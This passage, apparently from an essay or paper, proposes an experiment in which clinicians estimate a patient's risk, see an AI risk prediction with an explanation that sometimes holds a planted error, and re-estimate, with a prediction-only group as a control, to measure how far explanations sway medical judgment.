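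Risk predictions are probably harder to resist than wrong diagnoses, because a radiologist who doubts an explanation can look at the scan again, but a doctor can't check whether a patient will have a clot next month. Researchers could measure the effect by asking clinicians to estimate the risk, showing them a prediction with an explanation, and then asking again. A clinician who starts at 10%, sees a prediction of 50% and moves to 30% has moved halfway to the prediction. If clinicians move just as far when the explanation contains a planted error, its medical content isn't what persuades them. Giving another group only the prediction would show how much of the movement comes from the number alone.
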